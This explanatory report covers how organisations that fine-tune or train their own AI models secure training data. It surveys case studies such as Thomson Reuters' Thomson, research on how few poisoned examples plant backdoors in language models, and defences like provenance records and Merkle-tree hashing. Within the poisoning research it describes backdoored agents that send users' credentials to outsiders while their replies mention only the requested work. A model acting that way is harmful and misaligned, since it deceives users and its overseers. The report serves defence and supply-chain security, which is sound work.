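# How organisations that train their own AI models secure their training data

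## What organisations train and where their data comes from

A custom model is an AI model that an organisation trains or adapts for its own use or products. Most organisations take an existing model, the base model, and train it further on their own material, such as contracts, insurance files or their specialists' corrections. The base model is usually open-weight, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, but its developer often doesn't publish the training data. Securing the training data means making sure that nobody changes what the model learns without the organisation's knowledge. This takes more than protecting stored files, because many people handle the data and the base model's developer chose a large part of it before the organisation downloaded the model.

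Thomson Reuters, which publishes the Westlaw legal database and Reuters news, announced a custom model called Thomson in the summer of 2026. *Thomson*, the technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, names Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the model's starting points. A laboratory that Thomson Reuters founded with Imperial College London first changed the political and social values that the Qwen models expressed, and named the results Snowdon. Thomson Reuters then worked with DatologyAI, a data-curation company, to cut a pool of more than 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 200 billion. Roughly a third of what remained was proprietary material, drawn from decades of news, contracts, regulatory filings, case law and statutes. Another third consisted of such documents rewritten by other models. The last third came from DatologyAI's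 general stock of web text, mathematics, code and multilingual text, which the team added so the model would keep its general skills while it learned law and tax.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Harvey reports in its *Tenet Research Preview* that it trained the model on synthetic data, public legal data and data from human experts. Mercor and other outside firms helped build the expert datasets and review and repair the synthetic ones. The training ran on Fireworks AI, a managed training platform, which is an outside service that holds a customer's data and trains models on it.

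Less is public about the third case, TravelersLLM. The American insurer Travelers (2026) announced the model in June and said that its engineers had trained it on millions of company documents. In a later notice, Travelers gave the number as more than 3 million. The announcement does not name a base model, so outsiders cannot tell whose model TravelersLLM may have been built on or what it inherited from that model.

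### How many organisations do this

Organisations that train their own AI models are a minority. The Linux Foundation's *Kubernetes Fuels AI Growth; Organizational Culture Remains the Decisive Factor* reports that more than half of the organisations in a 2025 survey train no models at all. Traefik, a software vendor, interprets the same survey as showing that most of the others fine-tune existing models, that is, train them further on a smaller set of chosen examples. A vendor's interpretation is weak evidence, but the research firm Forrester describes the market similarly. It finds that most new custom models are open-weight models that have been trained further, and it calls their release "a relative trickle". It also lists companies that have retreated from general-purpose models of their own, including Databricks and ServiceNow.

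Other surveys suggest that training is more common. In February 2026, Futurum's *AI Workload Priorities Diversify as Enterprises Push Compute Beyond Training* (2026) reported that running finished models at scale was the main workload for only 35% of enterprises, with the rest spread over several kinds of training. However, Futurum surveyed people who make decisions about AI infrastructure, and their employers are more likely than most to train models. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, predicts in *Enterprises will deploy inference in-house — if they can* (2026) that few organisations will choose to train their own large language models. Its *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) reports that more organisations now perform AI training. Both can be true because "AI training" includes fine-tuning and the training of many non-language models.

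None of these sources counts custom models directly, but spending data offer a rough proxy. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses that use the expense platform Ramp paid for services that run open-weight models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Many of those customers presumably run the models unmodified.

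A few companies do train from scratch, usually on data that no general model was trained on. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* gives the example of Datadog, which monitors other companies' software and trained a forecasting model on its own operational measurements. The largest version has 2.5 billion parameters, well under a hundredth of the size of the larger Qwen model. Datadog left out all public datasets because the model was more accurate without them, but this also closes one route through which outsiders could influence the model.

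Other organisations usually do post-training, which covers all training after the first large training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The cost of Thomson helps to explain why. Chen and colleagues put the final training run of the larger model at under $450,000, and the whole programme, including staff, experiments, experts and suppliers, at about $40 million. The final run costs far less than the work of preparing for it, and much of that work is handling data.

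### From base model to retraining

Teams first choose a base model for its capability, licence, size and running cost. The choice is rarely permanent. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) says in *How we built Thomson* that Thomson Reuters has changed Thomson's base model many times. Each new base model has been trained on data that the company did not choose and, as IT Brew notes, usually cannot inspect. That data can have obvious effects on the model, such as political slant. Thomson Reuters knew to test for this slant and so could train it out. On its test of political neutrality, the larger Qwen model scored 51.5%, Snowdon 85.3% and the finished Thomson 97.3%.

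Chen and colleagues consider whether some properties of a base model might survive later training. They regard the research as exploratory and argue that developers have little incentive to remove benign properties in such a lasting way. That may well be right about developers, but it does not address a third party who slipped something into the developer's data.

Next the organisation collects data from its own archives, public datasets, websites and suppliers. Kardos-Nyheim describes finding the right content inside Thomson Reuters as a substantial exercise. The company then had to check its rights to each source. It has so far used less than a tenth of its content for this kind of training.

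A model learns facts and style from raw documents, but not how to answer a request, so people and other models write examples. For Snowdon, experts put questions to an early model and corrected or rewrote its answers, and the training then rewarded the corrected version over the original. Three open-source models similarly rewrote more answers, and another model removed rewrites that were out of date or evasive. For Thomson, qualified lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between pairs of answers. People also examined the models that rewrote the company's documents, but Chen and colleagues stress that the purpose was to choose which models to use, not to vet individual documents.

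Cleaning prepares the collected data for training. The Thomson team converted every source to one format, removed duplicates, and split or dropped documents by length. It also deleted passages that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with the evaluation tests. It then filtered out text that was too short, repetitive or badly formatted, and favoured text that was fluent and dense with information, qualities that a careful forgery can also have.

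Training takes several forms, and Thomson used most of them. Its model first read the 200 billion tokens, much as a new model reads its first training data. It then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Harvey relied on reinforcement learning. It built about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a set of client documents and an average of about 50 pass-or-fail criteria, and used another model, Kimi 2.6, to mark the attempts. Whoever writes the criteria or controls the marking model therefore shapes what the trained model learns, just as whoever writes a training document does.

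During evaluation, the team tests the model on work kept out of training. Harvey reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen legal tasks as Kimi K3. Thomson Reuters asked experts to compare answers from Thomson and its rivals in more than 3,000 conversations, without telling them which system wrote each answer. Tests like these measure how well a model does its job, but they don't show how it responds to inputs that nobody thought to try.

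At release, organisations put the model into products or make it available to others. Thomson Reuters uses Thomson in CoCounsel, its AI assistant for professionals. At Travelers, applications send each query to either TravelersLLM or an outside model, depending on the task, according to CIO Dive. Thomson Reuters has also published the weights of its smaller Thomson model, so others can now use it as a base for their own models.

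Many organisations then retrain on the questions their users ask, the answers they correct and the ratings they leave. Gradient Flow counts this feedback among the main attractions of owning a model. Thomson Reuters (2026), however, says that it never trains Thomson on customer data, and Harvey, the other legal company, used none for Tenet. Thousands of Thomson Reuters' own specialists do use Thomson and report its failures. Retraining can also start from the last custom model instead of a new base model. Chen and colleagues expect to work this way, and a flaw that remains after one round of training could then pass into the next.

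The table shows who can write to the data along the way. It does not imply that anyone in these groups has misused that access.

| Who | At which steps | What they can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website owners | Choosing a base model (through its developer's web data); collecting | Pages that end up in web text | Web text in DatologyAI's general stock |
| Dataset publishers | Collecting | Public datasets and later versions of them | Public legal data for Tenet |
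| Data suppliers | Collecting, generating, cleaning | Whole collections, and the choice of what stays in | DatologyAI for Thomson; Mercor for Tenet |
| Labellers and outside experts | Labelling, evaluation | Corrected answers, preferences, marking criteria | Experts who rewrote answers for Snowdon |
| Other models | Generating, cleaning, training | Rewritten documents, example answers, scores | Kimi 2.6, which marked Tenet's attempts |
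| Employees | Every step | Company documents, filter settings, the data mixture, training code | Travelers staff who built TravelersLLM |
| Users | Retraining | Conversations, corrections, ratings | Customers, whose data Thomson Reuters and Harvey exclude |

An employee with broad access can do the most damage in a single act, but employees are also the easiest people for an organisation to identify and supervise. Website owners can each do less damage because they control very little of the data, but they are harder to identify and supervise because the organisation has no relationship with most of them. The concern with the models is that someone has tampered with them or with the text they rewrite, since the models themselves have no motives that a contract or a background check could address.

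### Poisoning, bad data and theft

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Some attackers simply want to make the model worse at its job or tilt its answers on one subject. A subtler attack plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. Suppose an insurer trains a model to pick out doubtful claims, and someone slips in examples in which every claim from one repair shop is labelled sound. The finished model might handle all other claims correctly but accept any claim from that shop. The shop's name is the trigger, and an evaluation that never includes the name will not reveal the problem.

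Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data, but someone with access to the model file may not need any data. The Snowdon project showed, for a benign purpose, that editing a model's weights directly can change its behaviour. Before any further training, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated slanted answers from neutral ones, and altered the weights to suppress it. An intruder with the same access and skill could change a model's behaviour without altering any training documents.

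Ordinary bad data arises without anyone intending harm. Archives contain mistakes and superseded law, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models that rewrite documents sometimes introduce false information. Experts also disagree in good faith. Kardos-Nyheim cites a test in which three legal experts marked the same answers on a ten-point scale and differed by nearly two points on average. A reviewer often cannot tell from a single wrong record whether it is an accident or an attack. The two tend to differ across a whole dataset, because accidental errors mostly affect the model in different ways, while an attacker picks normal-looking examples that all train the same behaviour. A small number of planted documents can therefore be enough even when the training set is very large.

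Theft of training data can expose trade secrets or clients' private information, but it doesn't change what the model learns. Measures against theft, such as encrypting stored files, do little to stop an authorised supplier from sending bad data. A break-in can allow both theft and tampering, however, because a stolen password that lets someone read a training set will often let them change it too.

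Organisations have four main defences against poisoning and tampering. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what anyone has done to it since. The insurer can use it to check whether the claims file on its training server is the one its claims department exported. Filtering means checking the contents of the file for items that look harmful or out of place among their neighbours. In model checks, an organisation examines the base model and the finished one for malicious code in the model file or signs of a planted behaviour. Access control limits who can change the data, the model or the training system. Combined with monitoring, it also leaves a log in which the insurer can look up who added the repair shop's claims, and when.

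## How little planted data can change a model

How much these defences have to catch depends on how many planted examples an attacker needs. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published a study that gives good reason to doubt that larger models are harder to poison. That idea follows from measuring planted examples as a share of the training data, as researchers used to do. Zhang and colleagues, for example, studied an attacker who controls 0.1% of the text a model is trained on. Larger models are trained on more text, and 0.1% of it soon becomes more than most attackers could write or place.

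### The near-constant number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. This came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

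The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. In its account of the study, Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. A perplexity gap of more than 50 between the two versions meant the text was visibly damaged.

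None of the models reliably learned the behaviour from 100 documents. With 250, all four sizes learned it, and the gap had passed 200 by the end of training. The largest model learned it despite being trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Models of different sizes began to show the behaviour after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the sum is:

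- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training data, or about one token in 620,000

The same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. An attacker who needed to plant 0.1% of the largest model's data would have to place about 155,000 documents of this length.

In a second experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. It probably also helps the attacker that clean text almost never contains the trigger, and so does little to teach the model to ignore it.

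### A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples

In a separate test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, so that it refused harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The planted switch to German worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. That is 0.5% to 0.9% of the data for a company with 10,000 examples, 5% to 9% for one with 1,000, and less than 0.1% for one with 100,000. The share from the largest pretraining run, 0.00016%, can't be used to estimate how many poisoned examples are needed here, because 0.00016% of 10,000 examples is about a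 sixtieth of one example.

The number of poisoned examples needed rises as the dataset grows, but extremely slowly. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results in which the number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. On their curve for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a dataset 100 times as large raises the number needed for 80% success by about a sixth. They warn that other formulas would fit the same data. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, mattered much more than dataset size. Across the rates they tried, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90.

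### More complicated behaviours

Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours to learn. Souly and colleagues and Anthropic both say that more complex behaviours might need more planted data, and work from 2026 suggests that they do.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a behaviour in an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. When the trigger was present, the agent did the requested work but also sent the user's credentials to an outsider, and its reply mentioned only the requested work. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. The model never learned the behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often did. This confirms that the number of poisoned examples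 matters more than their share of the data, but the number required here was more than ten times the number that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Across four runs with identical data, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the training losses, the usual sign of how training is going, were almost the same. It therefore makes little sense to treat any particular number of poisoned examples as a safe limit. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often misbehaved without the trigger too, which makes the tampering much easier to notice.

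An attacker who can reach only the pretraining data needs still more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned (about 500,000 documents) and a rare string as the trigger, one version of the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of the test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4%. Ten times the 250 documents of the earlier study therefore had only a small effect, although Hu and colleagues ran this comparison only once at each level.

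### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Their smaller tests are somewhat encouraging. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language switch in Pythia. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, it took about 100,000 clean examples afterwards to bring the attack's success rate close to zero, so a company with only 10,000 could not count on the same effect.

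Corrective training worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar treatment nearly removed it from Pythia. However, these examples targeted the exact behaviour the team had planted, and a company that doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot write such examples.

Hu and colleagues, however, found that a backdoor in their agents survived three kinds of clean post-training, including reinforcement learning. The backdoor worked best when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. In that case the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so an organisation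 that downloads a base model could inherit such a backdoor and still see normal scores.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with model size. They planted a preference for one company over its competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The trends may differ because a general preference affects everyday answers, which clean training reshapes, while a triggered command does not show up during that training. Neither team trained a model close to the size of those Thomson Reuters and Harvey started from, so it is unclear which trend applies to those larger models.

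### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data, which should not happen if only the number of poisoned examples matters. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in response to prompts that contained a certain name. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the team mixed in 100,000 similar lists from the unmodified model, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name and to no other prompts.

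Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave two possible causes for the odd behaviour, the name and the number task, and the model attributes it to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

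Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training pulls towards the original model. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises L to 76%. The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples, since with only 50, L stays near 3% however much clean data the company adds. In the experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples.

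The formula is a simplification and the experiments used small models, but the results still matter to a company that buys data from several suppliers. The company might train a test model on one supplier's batch, find nothing wrong, and then unintentionally create the backdoor by mixing the batch with its own clean examples of the same task. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would reveal the backdoor only if the test included the trigger.

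The poisoned share of the data does matter for some attacks. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rando and Tramèr poisoned pairs of better and worse answers. Poisoning less than about 5% of the pairs failed to produce a backdoor that worked across all requests. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied attacks meant only to make a model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, they measured how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share ε. The increase roughly follows Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Extra clean data dilutes this general damage, which is also easier to notice because it shows up in ordinary tests.

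### Two narrow classifiers

Many custom models do a narrower job than a chatbot. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, studied one such job, classifying security alerts as malicious or benign. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on 1,000 invented alerts, of which 150 were malicious. For the poisoned version, they added 100 malicious alerts from a single user, Alice, all labelled benign, which made up about 9% of the combined set.

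| Model | Overall accuracy | Malicious alerts from Alice that it dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

A security team that compared the poisoned models only with the originals would see accuracy more than quadruple, but would miss that the poisoned models ignore every attack from Alice's account. A team that had also trained a clean Llama model would notice that the poisoned one scored 13 points lower. With Qwen, the gap is small enough to be mistaken for normal variation between training runs.

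The experiment does not clearly show a targeted blind spot, because the poisoned models may have dismissed every alert. Since 85% of the clean alerts were benign, a model that did this would score about as well as the poisoned models did. The accuracy of the original Qwen model and that of the poisoned models also add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original flagged every alert and the poisoned models dismissed every one. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models treated malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether the blind spot was targeted. They acknowledge that their alerts were far simpler and more uniform than real ones.

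*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides cleaner evidence. Lelle used 546 examples to train a small model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack an AI system. With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger planted in them had almost no effect. With 25, a little over 4% of the data, the model classified every malicious test input that contained the trigger as safe. Its accuracy on normal inputs was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning. A larger model from the same family needed only about 15 poisoned examples. So few may have been enough because a classifier has only two possible answers.

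### Private data compared with the web

Far fewer people can write to a company's training set than to the web. Anthropic argues that attackers have always struggled more with getting their text into the training data than with producing enough of it. Graf and colleagues estimated how hard this is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. In a sample of 181,857 web pages, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of test comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of one public dataset. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that a planted comment reaches the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues, who simulated the process and posted nothing on real sites, say automated tools could manage this.

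If nobody checks additions to a company's training set, an attacker who can already write to it can get every planted example in. The attacker then needs between a few dozen and about a thousand examples, depending on the behaviour they want the model to learn.

A reviewer is more likely to find a planted example in a small dataset, because each one makes up a larger share of the data. The next table shows the chance that a random sample of 100 items contains at least one planted example. The figures are based on the assumptions that the counts from the experiments also apply to a dataset of 10,000 items, and that ordinary web documents are as long as the planted ones.

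| Planted behaviour | Training data | Planted items | Chance that a sample of 100 contains one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 260 billion tokens of web text | 250 | 0.02% |
| Passing malicious inputs (Lelle) | 10,000 examples | 25 | 22% |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | 10,000 examples | 50–90 | 39–60% |
| Theft of credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 10,000 examples | 1,000 | Over 99% |

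The reviewer still has to recognise a planted example. Gibberish stands out, but the number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues looked like any other number lists. For the insurer whose model accepts every claim from one repair shop, the planted items would be real claims with the wrong label, and a busy shop could easily account for 90 claims in 10,000. A reviewer would have to reinvestigate every claim to find the false labels.

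Some custom models also learn from datasets too large for this kind of review. Thomson was trained on 200 billion tokens, and 250 documents like those in the main study would make up about 0.0002% of that. The base model has also already learned from its developer's web data, so an attacker could plant documents in either that data or the private dataset.

Insiders matter most on the private route. A single employee who can edit labels in bulk could change 90 of them in one sitting without changing the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues note that attackers might also infiltrate outside contractors, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

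## Recording where data came from and proving it is unchanged

A few dozen planted examples can be enough to change a custom model, and someone who reads them may see nothing wrong. An organisation therefore needs to decide which data to accept before training on it, and then make sure that nobody changes the accepted data. Provenance records help with the decision, and hashes and digital signatures help show that the accepted data is unchanged.

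### How IBM admits a dataset

IBM trains its Granite language models from scratch, so it chooses all of their training data. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, its researchers collected about 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data and trained the models on a very small part of it. New data must pass a company-wide clearance review.

Suppose a Granite researcher wants to add a collection of news articles that another company sells. The researcher first has to describe the collection to reviewers. According to IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), the reviewers need to know where the data originated, how it has moved and changed since, and what limits apply to its use. They also need to know whether IBM wants it for pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment, evaluation, or generating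 synthetic data, because a licence may let a company test a model on some articles but not train one on them. Public information about a dataset can be wrong or missing, and staff then have to track down the details by hand.

Organisations also have to decide whether a source is acceptable. IBM Research says that the Granite team kept to authoritative sources and avoided copyrighted content and sites hosted outside the US and the EU, where it considers misleading information harder to identify. Researchers can also check new web data against a list of foreign, state-backed disinformation sites supplied by the company NewsGuard. IBM's answers to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, in the *IBM Transparency Report*, describe two further checks. IBM removes pages whose addresses are on a blocklist for pirated or harmful content, and it removes code whose licence is not on an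 approved list.

IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology developed the review programme, and AI leads in the business units run it. IBM's case studies do not name the person or team that makes the final decision on a dataset. The Granite team labels each document with its type, licence status and other details, and keeps the data in an internal store that restricts and logs access.

Most of these questions concern law and quality, and an attacker could answer them all correctly. A poisoned article on an American site with a permissive licence would probably pass. NewsGuard's list covers known disinformation sites, so it would miss a comment planted on a respectable site, the route Graf and colleagues studied. Clearance still reduces the number of people who can get text into the training data, and it leaves a record of who supplied what.

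Outsiders have checked parts of this process. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, counted 20 named data sources for an early Granite model but found it unclear which data was under copyright or licence. IBM Research says that Granite later scored 95% on the same index, the highest score so far. However, a developer can disclose a source without knowing it is poisoned. Schellman, which audited IBM for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, was the only independent company with direct access to the training data.

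IBM has also tried to make clearance faster. With 18 other companies, it wrote the Data Provenance Standards for the Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium. The standards are a common vocabulary for describing datasets. To test them, IBM's developers and researchers used them to describe several kinds of dataset, and its AI ethics specialists checked the descriptions. IBM then recommended making the intended use a mandatory field. It also suggested asking which privacy tool the supplier had used, rather than whether the data was anonymous, because judging whether data is anonymous requires legal knowledge.

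IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* estimates that, over eight months from early 2024, processing time for clearance requests fell by 58% for third-party data and by 62% for IBM's own data. It does not say how long requests took before. IBM credits the standards with only part of the savings, because it also changed its technology and procedures. The paper gives two totals for the datasets and models cleared for possible reuse, more than 2,000 and more than 1,000. All these figures are IBM's own, and it has a commercial interest in good results because it sells the governance software that the programme uses.

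### From source to model version

Clearance produces a record for each dataset, but a team also needs to know which models used it. A lineage record links each source to the dataset versions that contain it, and each version to the models trained on it. IBM Research says it tracks the exact documents it used for training and keeps a record of most of the data it discarded.

Suppose the insurer with the claims model buys repair estimates from a supplier, and learns in June that someone tampered with the March delivery. The lineage shows that this delivery went into versions 7 and 8 of the training dataset, and that the April and May models were trained on those versions. The insurer can switch back to its February model while it trains a new one. If the record of discarded data had shown that the cleaning step removed the whole March delivery, the insurer would know that the April and May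 models were unaffected. Without these records, the insurer would have to suspect every model it had trained since March.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that went into an AI system. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* divides this list into six areas. The table gives examples of what each area might contain and what the insurer could look up after discovering the bad delivery.

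| Area | Example of an entry | What the insurer could look up |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Source, licence, and whether a model generated the data | Which dataset versions contain the March delivery |
| Data processing | Filtering and removal of duplicates | Whether any step removed the delivery |
| Models | Weights and earlier versions | Which models learned from it, and which later models started from those |
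| Code | Software components | Whether the supplier's conversion script also handled other data |
| Hardware | Machines used for training | Which machines held the files |
| Governance | Clearances and policies | Who approved the supplier, and for what purpose |

Two formats for software bills of materials are now expanding to cover AI. The Linux Foundation introduced SPDX in 2010 to make software licences easier to track, and the security organisation OWASP followed with CycloneDX in 2017. IBM drew on both when it published details of the Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in JSON, a common format that software can read. IBM Research calls this a first step towards a full bill of materials and says most of the missing information already exists inside the company. Other developers usually describe their models in ordinary documents. Each developer uses a different layout, so the documents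 are hard to search automatically.

A bill of materials is only as accurate as the information people put into it, and it does not prove that the file on the training server is the one it describes. Proving this requires a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which in practice changes whenever the file changes.

### Web addresses without hashes

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can change the contents of a dataset that has no hashes. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and could break copyright or privacy rules. Each team that uses such a list downloads the images itself, sometimes years after the compilers did. By then some domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the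 old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compilers and the later users see different content.

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought domains that hosted at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the datasets studied. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. The team simulated an attack on its own copy of this dataset by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. An attacker could not change the captions, so the team chose images whose captions already mentioned the object it wanted the model to identify. The trained model then misidentified the target image in 60% of cases.

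To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought several expired domains and logged the requests without serving any images. It counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. It found no sign that anyone had already carried out such an attack.

Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets in their original study now follow their recommendations for integrity checks, and that they added support for these checks to the most popular download tool. However, three large datasets released after the study first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

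Publishing hashes helps only if someone compares them with the downloaded files. Two older face datasets included hashes, but nearly all the third-party tools for downloading them ignored the hashes. To detect changed images, the hashes must also cover the images themselves. One LAION release has hashes of the image addresses and captions, which stay the same when someone replaces the image.

Strict checks can also reject a lot of harmless data. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed since the dataset's release, so rejecting every changed image would have removed about 45% of the dataset or more. Researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing that looked malicious. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, and either change produces a new hash. A company can avoid much of this problem by downloading the data once, then storing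 and hashing its own copy. The contents of that first download would still depend on whoever controlled the addresses that day.

### Four files and one fingerprint

Suppose the insurer stores its training data in four files, three containing a year of claims each and one listing repair shops. The team computes a hash of each file. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash serves as a fingerprint for the whole dataset.

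Later, someone with access to the server opens the 2024 file and changes one claim from "doubtful" to "sound". The table shows the hashes before and after the change. They are invented and have four characters each, whereas hashes from SHA-256, a widely used method, have 64.

| Item | Hash at signing | Hash before training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims 2022 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| Claims 2023 | b17c | b17c |
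| Claims 2024 | 82e0 | **d45b** |
| Repair shops | 0c66 | 0c66 |
| Claims 2022 + claims 2023 | 7ad1 | 7ad1 |
| Claims 2024 + repair shops | e938 | **15f2** |
| Whole dataset | 4b0e | **a6c7** |

The last row alone shows that something has changed. The team finds the altered file by working back through the tree. The first pair's hash still matches, so the change must be in the second pair, where only the 2024 file has a new hash. Each step halves the number of files left to search, so finding one altered file among a million takes about 20 steps.

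This works only if the saved fingerprint is genuine. An intruder who can edit the claims may also be able to replace 4b0e with a6c7 in the team's records. The team therefore signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can compute a6c7 but cannot produce the team's signature for it unless the private key is on the same server and the intruder can use it.

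Before training starts, the training system recomputes every hash from the files. It then checks the signature and stops if the hashes differ from the recorded ones. It must also check whose key produced the signature, because an intruder can sign an altered dataset with their own key.

Legitimate changes also alter the fingerprint. If the team removes duplicate claims from dataset 4b0e, the cleaned dataset has a new fingerprint, say 91fd, which the old signature does not cover. The team can link the two with an attestation, a signed statement that someone carried out a given step on given inputs and produced given outputs. Here, it would record that a particular version of the duplicate-removal script turned 4b0e into 91fd. The attestation for the next step must list 91fd as its input. If someone swaps the files between the two steps, the fingerprints will not match and the training system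 can reject the data. The open framework in-toto provides a format for attestations and lets an organisation specify the order of the steps and who may carry out each one.

Someone could still tamper with the step itself. If an employee rewrote the script so that it also added 25 false claims, the attestation would correctly record the script, the input and the output. That record would help an investigator trace the false claims to that step, but only after someone had noticed them.

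### What the checks cost

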